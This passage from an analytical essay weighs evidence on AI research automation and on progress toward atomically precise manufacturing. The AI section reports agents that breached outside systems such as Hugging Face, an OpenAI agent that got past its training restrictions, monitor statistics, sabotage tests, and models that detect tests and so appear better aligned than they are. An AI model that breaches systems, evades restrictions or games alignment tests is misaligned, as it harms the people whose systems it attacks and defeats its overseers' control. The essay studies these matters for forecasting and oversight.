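| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| Tenth doubling | 7 weeks | 7.5 years |
| All ten | 4.5 years | 33 years |

These numbers are invented, but they show why early evidence is weak. After two doublings the paths are only about five months apart, and no existing measure of AI's ability is precise enough to reliably detect a difference that small.

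In the **Amdahl's law** model, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole process, just as slow experiments do in laboratory work. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If an AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, the whole process becomes only 4.8 times as fast. Even a faster AI can't make the process five times as fast unless it also does some of the remaining 20%.

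In the **expanding pie** model, people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Once AI writes the code, for instance, researchers may spend their time checking whether thousands of automated experiments tested what they were supposed to. Progress could be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

### Why the data may not settle the dispute

The models make different predictions about what an observer inside an AI company would eventually see:

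| Model | Share of today's research tasks that AI does | Pace of AI progress | Work left for human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises to nearly all | Keeps accelerating | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | Rises to nearly all | Speeds up, then slows | Shrinks, even though AI has stopped improving much |
| Amdahl's law | Rises, then sticks | Settles at a moderately faster rate | The same few tasks, which AI still can't do |
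| Expanding pie | Rises to nearly all | May be very fast | New tasks keep replacing old ones |

Of the three measures, the share of tasks is the easiest to picture but the least informative, because it rises for some time under all four models and approaches 100% under three of them. The pace of progress distinguishes explosion from fizzle, but only after the point when a slowdown would have begun. The work left for people distinguishes Amdahl's law from the expanding pie, but only if someone records how researchers spend their time.

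Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the disagreement in advance, because both sides can explain away results that don't fit their view. If AI has trouble using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress will take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expect fast progress will blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict a sudden catch-up once it is fixed. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress will predict that this speeds up the rest. Those who expect slow progress will say that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

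Because each reply is reasonable, most observations have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The two sides could make the data more useful by saying beforehand how long a bottleneck would have to last, or how many bottlenecks would have to disappear, to change their minds.

### The ladder of research tasks

Benchmarks can give earlier evidence than events inside companies, since a model has to be able to do a task before anyone relies on it to. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks on a ladder, roughly in order of difficulty:

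1. **Engineering**: writing and debugging code, managing computers, designing chips
2. **Conducting experiments**: running them, gathering data and analysing the results
3. **Ideation**: proposing experiments and seeing what follows from them
4. **Strategy and leadership**: choosing a direction and directing a whole programme of research

AI has advanced furthest in engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one figure, but The Decoder reported over 90% when it covered the same announcement. Neither figure measures how much harder the remaining code is to write.

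On the second rung, CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing an experiment is easier than running a new one because someone has already decided what to measure and shown that the experiment can work.

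The evidence on the third rung is mixed. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. But choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, and models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the two upper rungs. A realistic benchmark would need a company's private code, data and records of past experiments.

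One suggestion is to track how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next on a ladder of increasingly difficult tasks. This is a sensible use of limited evidence, but it may give little warning, because good data about the top rungs may appear only shortly before AI can do every task on the ladder.

### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) covers both the extent of automation and its effects on safety. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since AI agents leave detailed logs and people can monitor them continuously. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce far more work than people can read, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the ability to spot mistakes in it.

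Many of their 14 metrics serve several purposes. The table puts each one under its main purpose.

| What it measures | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | Scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams |
| How much AI does in practice | Staff surveys; use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
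| How fast AI is improving | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result |
| Whether oversight works | Tests of whether monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research; defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review |
| Whether more oversight is needed | Tests for misaligned behaviour; real incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, a company might involve AI in more high-stakes decisions because AI has become more reliable, which would be good news. But if defects in AI-generated work were also rising, the trend would be alarming.

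They also describe how each metric can mislead. In the sabotage tests, for example, the researchers tell the AI to misbehave, so the results show whether monitors would catch it but not whether it would misbehave without being told to. Models can also increasingly detect tests, so tests for misaligned behaviour may make them look better aligned than they are.

Companies already publish some of this information when it makes them look good. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Toner and colleagues are wary of strict legal duties to disclose, because companies now tell officials quite a lot informally, and such duties could give lawyers more say over what the companies share.

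### Readings from inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI R&D its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

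Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work that month was at AL3 or above, and the work Claude led was at AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. None was at AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem and decide what to do about it. AL5 is therefore close to the one of Etzioni's "canaries", or warning signs, that has not yet appeared.

This large jump may overstate how much Claude's abilities changed. If most tasks were just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of them into AL4.

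Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used AI to make the index. Vlădescu (2026) explains in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* that one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research activities, another investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

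The choice of what to count may matter even more. AI agents leave written records of nearly everything they do, while a researcher's decisive idea may go unrecorded. Cheap AI labour also encourages people to run minor experiments they would previously have skipped. Both effects would raise AI's share of recorded activities even if people did as much of the important work as ever.

Anthropic also released oversight figures for August, when about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks and passed about 50 of them to people.

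Business Today adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people examine 50 through this system, or roughly one in every one to two million. The arrangement is safe only if the automatic monitors are good at choosing those 50. The published numbers don't show how good they are, because they include only what the monitors caught.

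OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced on 6 September that it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI chose the definition and the deadline, and made the measurements itself. Its agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when they work without help, so the intern needs considerable supervision. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

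### Whether research has sped up

The most independent evidence of the effect on progress is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and saw information about training, computing power and unreleased models. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

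METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research, although it was very unsure of this share. If the estimate is right, progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and few contributions so far have been fully autonomous.

Some employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This could be consistent with METR's estimate if AI sped up only part of their work. By Amdahl's law, if AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic reports this kind of bottleneck. According to The Next Web, people there now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

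The 1.9 figure warrants caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic was also allowed to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Readers therefore have to rely more than usual on METR's judgement of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

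Industry-wide data shows no such change. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, and its top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year. Anthropic may have sped up without the industry doing so, or the two indexes may measure different things. This evidence doesn't rule out a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, but nobody has established one.

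Anthropic and OpenAI had specified in advance what rate of AI progress would concern them. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, set its top threshold for AI research at two years' worth of progress in one year, measured at the average 2018–2024 rate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its threshold at developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. METR's estimate is close to Anthropic's threshold and well below OpenAI's, though the comparison is loose because the baselines differ and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

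The opinions of people at AI companies are another indicator, which Toner and colleagues rate as valuable and easy to collect. Vlădescu reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to expect AI to be able to build itself by the end of 2028, but now considers 2027 more likely. Like others at these companies, Clark has inside information and a stake in rapid progress.

### Employment as a late sign

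Employment is a lagging indicator of AI's impact on the world. Toner and colleagues include hiring at AI companies among their indicators, but warn that if automation moved quickly, staff might have little left to do before the company changed its hiring.

*Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) summarises an internal study that Anthropic published in October. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of new technical hires who were junior fell from 27% to 9%. The use of agents grew greatly over a similar period. By August, employees' agents were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked, although running time isn't the same as useful work.

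Toner and colleagues suggested watching for roughly this pattern, in which a company stops hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work. But the number of technical staff kept growing, and Anthropic was expanding and reorganising throughout, so the study can't show that AI caused the change. Growth in staff isn't evidence against rapid automation either, because under the Amdahl's law model, a company whose agents produce a great deal of work needs more people to do what the agents can't. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produced in interactive sessions would have taken more than half the working week.

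The wider labour market shows a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Someone relying on total employment would have seen almost nothing unusual while AI went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

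### Incidents, and who responded

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, earlier that month. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports similar cases at Anthropic going back to April.

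These incidents are only modest evidence that transformative AI is near, since a system can be good at breaking into computers and poor at most other work. They are much stronger evidence that companies couldn't fully control the systems they already had. They also show that warnings can be slow to reach the people who need them. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, and Anthropic disclosed its earliest case at least about three months after it happened.

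Both companies then slowed down. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI started the large run, another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its next model in October.

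So companies do respond to some warnings, within weeks and at real cost. These cases don't fit very well with Yudkowsky's expectation that every sign would be open to dispute, because an intrusion has an identifiable date and victim. But such incidents are unusually easy warnings to accept, because stopping after an attack also protects a company from lawsuits and angry customers. It has no such reason to stop when an index rises from 1% to 26%. The September incident suggests that the earlier response wasn't enough, although a company that watches its agents more closely will also catch more incidents.

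Alarms that companies set in advance have had less effect. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It responded by limiting the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, but still began releasing the model two days later. Anthropic had weakened one of its alarms in February by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

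Governments could set alarms that companies can't change, but the American response relied mostly on voluntary measures. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies by September, though Axios reports that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" AI.

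## Warning signs of advanced nanotechnology

People who have studied advanced nanotechnology mostly expect many years of warning before it arrives. Snodin pictures a long period of development during which the field comes to resemble today's AI, with well-known companies and many university groups working on it. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2014 and 2015 thought a sudden jump in dangerous abilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise close observers, unless a government had developed the technology in secret.

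This expectation assumes that many hard steps remain, that the work needs a large field visible to outsiders, and that nobody could easily do it in secret. Open Philanthropy was less confident than its interviewees. It listed the time between the first signs that APM is feasible and its use as a question for further research.

### How the warning could be short

Snodin's claim is about a typical future, but a planner today may care most about futures in which the technology arrives soon. Suppose there is a 90% chance that progress is gradual and gives 25 years' warning, and a 10% chance that it is fast and gives five. The average warning is 23 years. But if gradual progress always takes until after 2050, any arrival before then will come with only five years' warning. Snodin says that anyone preparing for the next twenty years should concentrate on cases where progress is surprisingly quick.

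He thinks the most likely technical surprise is that the hard path, which builds with scanning probe microscopes, turns out to be much easier than it looks. He doesn't consider it the most promising route, but when he wrote in 2022, it was receiving most of the funding aimed directly at APM.

AI could also shorten the time between milestones, so anyone monitoring progress should record how long each one took as well as whether it was reached. If the gaps start to shrink, the remaining ones will probably be shorter than earlier gaps would suggest.

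Open Philanthropy's interviewees disagreed about whether a secret "Manhattan Project" was plausible. In one version, a government develops several component technologies at once and designs its products in advance, so that it can make them as soon as the first factory works. The early stages of APM need far fewer people than the original Manhattan Project, which employed over 100,000. The main paper on the most advanced hard-path method has sixty authors, all from one company, and a government could hide a group of that size. However, a secret group would have to solve every problem without outside help, and the later stages would probably need many more people.

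### The hard path: building with microscopes

In 1989 researchers at IBM slid xenon atoms across a metal surface that held them only weakly. Machine parts need much stronger chemical bonds. *Complex patterning by vertical interchange atom manipulation using atomic force microscopy* (Sugimoto, Pou and colleagues, 2008) describes exchanging single atoms between a microscope tip and a surface by bringing the two together. But researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, which makes it hard to get the same reaction twice. In 2022 Snodin wrote that atom manipulation hadn't improved very much since IBM's demonstration.

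The Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies has since found a way round the problem. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reverse the usual roles of tip and surface:

1. They heat a silicon chip with a tiny pyramid on it to 1,200°C. This leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide at the top, which becomes the building site.
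2. They scatter molecules on a second piece of silicon. The useful ones stand upright on three legs and hold up a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap.
3. They move the terrace over one of these molecules, which works like a microscope tip and gives an image of the terrace.
4. They remove the iodine with a higher voltage, which leaves a highly reactive end.
5. They switch the voltage off, line the molecule up with the chosen atom and push the two surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time until a reaction happens.
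6. They move to an unused molecule nearby and take another image to check the result.

In their first test, a molecule removed the chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Five months later the company reported adding atoms as well. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, the researchers remove two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive spot, where the molecule leaves its pair of carbon atoms. They can also add a second pair to the first, making a chain of four.

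| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing this eight-atom pattern without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The single pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

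The next month, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that, on bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). It often pulled out a silicon atom instead. A modified molecule, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of germanium, removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The researchers used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms. They also removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step, an early form of error correction.

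All these results come from the company's own preprints, and Blue and colleagues say the underlying data isn't public because it is the company's intellectual property. The results would be more convincing if another laboratory repeated them.

A hundred successes in a row is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a process that fails about 3% of the time could still produce such a run. A factory making parts of a billion atoms might need an error rate as low as one in ten billion operations. Placing a pair of carbon atoms currently fails about once in 15 attempts. That rate would have to halve about 29 times, which would take until the mid-2050s at one halving a year, or until the 2080s at one every two years. Nobody knows how fast it will fall. Better error correction would make the target easier to reach.

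Speed is at least as large a problem. If each placement takes ten minutes, including the images, one instrument working without a break could place about 53,000 pairs of carbon atoms a year. At that rate, a part with a billion carbon atoms would take about 9,500 years, so the hard path needs many tips working at once.

Zyvex Labs, a company in Texas, has worked on this for a simpler operation, in which a microscope tip removes hydrogen atoms from silicon in a chosen pattern and other chemicals can then stick to the exposed places. According to Zyvex Labs' *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography*, in 2024 the company copied a chip-industry test pattern with lines 7.7 nanometres apart instead of 19. Speed is a difficulty because, according to the same page, halving the size of the details with conventional methods makes the work take about 32 times as long. One approach is to use many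 tips at once, which is the subject of *Highly parallel scanning tunneling microscope based hydrogen depassivation lithography*, from Zyvex and the University of Texas at Dallas. Another is to make one precise stamp slowly and print from it many times. Owen, Fuchs and colleagues describe their work on such stamps in *Fabrication of Atomically-precise Nanoimprint Masks by STM Lithography*.

These results suggest a rough order of milestones:

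| Milestone on the hard path | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moving single atoms on a flat surface | Reached in 1989 |
| Bonding small molecules at chosen places by pushing | Reached, with 93% success |
| Adding to what is already there | Begun, with chains of four carbon atoms |
| Hundreds of steps in one structure, with errors repaired | Far off; published structures took about ten |
| Many tips assembling at once | Under development for removing hydrogen, not for assembly |
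| Reliable assembly at room temperature | CBN's reported additions were at 4 kelvin |
| Building a working tool, then most of a machine | Not reached |

The middle rows list the most important warning signs. A stiff block of a few hundred atoms, with flat sides and a known error rate, would be a much stronger sign than a larger flat pattern, because someone could use such blocks to make a tool.

### The soft path: building with DNA and proteins

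The soft path starts with the opposite strength, quantity. Shvydun and colleagues mention that even a tiny batch of DNA origami contains about a trillion copies of the design, and that researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors this way. The soft path lacks a machine that puts small molecules where a designer wants them. Adam Marblestone calls this general ability "positional chemistry", and has analysed its bottlenecks and past attempts to achieve it.

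The first step beyond folding is controlled movement. In *A self-assembled nanoscale robotic arm controlled by electric fields* (2018), Kopperger, List and colleagues attached a 25-nanometre DNA arm to a DNA platform and used electric fields to swing it to a chosen position within milliseconds. Earlier DNA machines usually moved only when new strands drifted into place, which took much longer. The arm can carry a molecule, but it isn't stiff or accurate enough to control which atom the molecule reacts with.

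Designed proteins are at an earlier stage. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (Courbet, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) describes protein rings that fit round protein axles. Images of the assemblies suggest that the rings can sit in several positions, but nothing drives them in a particular direction. The Tumbleweed protein does move in a chosen direction, but it walks rather than rotates.

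*Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes a DNA robot that goes further towards assembly. The device, about 100 nanometres across, grips DNA parts, folds to bring them together, holds them while ultraviolet light welds them, and lets go. Researchers control each cycle with heat and light. The device can also assemble copies of itself.

This self-copying robot is less significant for APM than it sounds, because chemists supply it with large DNA parts that already contain nearly all of the information and most of the bonds. It is a bit like a machine that can bolt together another machine from a complete kit. Recording how small and simple the supplied parts are would be a useful way to follow progress. If later versions could build themselves from short strands, and then from single DNA letters or other small molecules, the approach would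 be getting closer to a factory.

The remaining milestones are in roughly this order:

- a protein or DNA machine that adds small building blocks in any sequence a user chooses
- building blocks stiff enough to hold the next block in place more accurately
- a machine made of those blocks that works better than the one that made it
- a machine that makes most of its own parts from simple chemicals
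- a version that works without surrounding water

The second and third milestones would be especially informative because Richard Jones doubts that anyone can get from soft machines to stiff ones. A stiffer second generation would answer part of his objection, but larger or cheaper DNA shapes wouldn't.

Some recent progress on the soft path is in production methods rather than in the machines themselves. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a newsletter on molecular nanotechnology, lists new rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding DNA faster and with fewer failures, and a computational method for designing DNA structures about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Both should help anyone who later wants to make DNA machines in bulk.

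### Money, companies and patents

Laboratory results aren't the only signs, and some others come earlier. CBN Nano Technologies is a good test of how much notice they give:

| Date | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The company is incorporated in Ottawa |
| July 2019 | Canada's government announces funding for it |
| 2023 | A US patent on methods of mechanosynthesis |
| August 2025 | A preprint on its molecular tools |
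| December 2025 | Removal of single hydrogen atoms |
| May and June 2026 | Addition of carbon and removal of silicon |

In a 2019 news release, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, the Government of Canada promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project that it said would be the first in the world to make products with atomic precision on a commercial scale. The release came almost seven years before the company's best results, so it gave readers plenty of warning.

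*Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (Henderson, 2019) reported that the budget was for five years, which is C$44 million a year, or about US$33 million at the time. If Snodin's guess of $10 million to $100 million a year for the whole world was right, this project may have been a large part of the total. The US Department of Energy's *Atomically-Precise Manufacturing for 2D-Designed Materials* (2019) gives a total budget of $2.9 million for a project led by Zyvex. One of the department's targets was an atomically precise circuit covering a square micrometre, an area with about seven million silicon atoms on its surface.

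The Canadian project shows that progress doesn't need a large field, and that an outsider can know a project exists without knowing how well it is going. Between 2019 and 2025, a monitor would have found patents more useful than most news about the company. Barrera and colleagues made their molecule by following a recent patent, so at least part of the method was public before their results were.

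Companies can form to pursue APM decades before it is near, although new companies are often suggested as a warning sign. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives them as an example of why warnings are very likely. An entrepreneur founded Zyvex in 1997 to pursue molecular manufacturing, and nearly thirty years later nobody has a nanofactory. In 2022 Zyvex began taking orders for a machine that the physicist Michelle Simmons called the first commercial tool for patterning with atomic precision (AIwire, 2022). The machine is a real achievement, but Zyvex's John Randall told Dallas Innovates that it wasn't aimed at manufacturing.

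Hiring can mislead in the same way. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on the theory for more than two decades, are co-authors of CBN's three main papers. Their involvement shows the company's goal, but both men worked at Zyvex in the early 2000s, so their involvement is weak evidence of how soon the company will succeed.

Snodin also mentions a sudden stop in publications, the clue that Flyorov noticed in 1942. This sign would be hard to interpret in such a small field. If CBN stopped publishing next year, it might have joined a secret project, started protecting a valuable product or run out of money. A monitor would need to check whether its staff had left, whether it was still buying equipment and whether other groups had also stopped publishing. So far, CBN has become more open. Thanabalasingam (2026) presented the method to Canadian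 physicists in June, in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*.

### Telling APM from ordinary nanoscience

Most results in nanoscience would happen whether or not APM was near, because people want them for other reasons. Chip makers want finer patterns, and drug companies want proteins that stick to their targets. Such results have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even when they use the same tools as APM. Results are more informative when they have little use except as a step towards machines that build machines.

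| Result | Useful without APM? | Does a device choose where parts bond? | Does it make machine parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer patterns on silicon | Yes, for quantum devices and chips | It chooses only which atoms to remove | No |
| Designed proteins that bind a drug target | Yes, for medicine | No | No |
| CBN's carbon chains | Perhaps, for electronics | Yes | No |
| The DNA robot that copies itself | Not much yet | Yes, for large ready-made parts | Yes, from ready-made parts |
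| A tool that builds a working replacement for its own tip from small molecules | Not much | Yes | Yes |

The last row is hypothetical. Suppose someone gives APM a 2% chance of arriving within ten years. They think there is a 50% chance of seeing such a tool soon if APM is that near, and only a 1% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 50, so seeing the tool should raise their estimate from 2% to about 50%. A pattern with lines 5 nanometres apart might have a 90% chance of appearing if APM is near and an 80% chance if it isn't, so seeing one would raise the estimate only to 2.2%. These percentages are invented, but anyone who disagrees can substitute their own before the result arrives.

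The reason for funding the work is weaker evidence than the work's results. Canadian Bank Note, CBN Nano Technologies' sister company, makes passports and currency, and one of its aims is security features that nobody can forge. This gives the early steps some commercial value, which Snodin thought they mostly lacked. The field could therefore grow sooner than he expected, but the company could also stop at a profitable security feature, much as Zyvex came to sell a patterning tool.

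### Watching or preparing

If the warning will be long, it seems sensible to watch the field cheaply and prepare later. Snodin accepts much of this argument, but he says it depends on how much of the preparation people can do in parallel and how much they have to do in sequence. The warning has to be at least as long as

time to recognise the sign + time for the longest sequence of tasks

Suppose people need two years to agree that a warning sign is real, and preparation consists of six tasks that take two years each. If six teams can work at the same time, four years' warning is enough. If each task depends on the one before, they need 14 years. With a 25-year warning, they can wait for the sign in either case. With a five-year warning, they can wait only if the tasks can be done in parallel. If the tasks are sequential, they have to start before the sign appears, and hiring more people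 afterwards wouldn't help much.

Some of the work seems to be sequential. Open Philanthropy thought that policy research might achieve little until people agreed more on whether APM is feasible and when it might arrive. Officials are unlikely to negotiate rules for a machine that most scientists think is impossible, so someone has to assess feasibility first. Snodin adds that new researchers need time to learn the subject and agree on basic concepts. Other work is easier to do in parallel. For example, separate teams could study export controls, factory designs that exclude weapons, and the effects on trade.

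Funding more research would answer many questions about feasibility, but it would also bring the technology closer, which makes it a risky way to prepare. Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. Reviewing published experiments, agreeing on how to measure error rates and training a few advisers would cost far less and speed up development less. Such a review is more worthwhile now that the CBN results include hundreds of recorded operations to examine.

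Snodin recommended a small amount of preparation alongside careful monitoring. In 2022 he suggested that, within three years, two or three people should be spending at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy. He also proposed asking what people would do if they knew the technology would arrive in 2032. Tasks that everyone would wish they had already started are good candidates to start now. The exercise is useful even to someone who thinks 2032 is extremely unlikely, because it produces a plan in case the technology arrives early.

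Monitoring needs only a few people, but they have to do it regularly. Marblestone advised checking from time to time on the state of the science, the likely risks and benefits, and whether a central project or many separate ones would make better progress. Recording four things each year would cover most of the milestones on both paths: the longest assembly sequence, the error rate per step, the number of tips working at once, and the smallest parts a self-copying machine can use.

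In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, about one full-time-equivalent person was working on nanotechnology strategy. Snodin thought the Foresight Institute accounted for 0.2 to 0.6 of a person. Some public monitoring in 2026 is informal. A reader shared CBN's May preprint on the forum LessWrong in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures*, and Brevix publishes a weekly newsletter. In its June coverage, Brevix named CBN and a new company that designs proteins to bind to cell receptors as the clearest commercial signals. The protein company could do well in medicine without bringing a nanofactory any closer.
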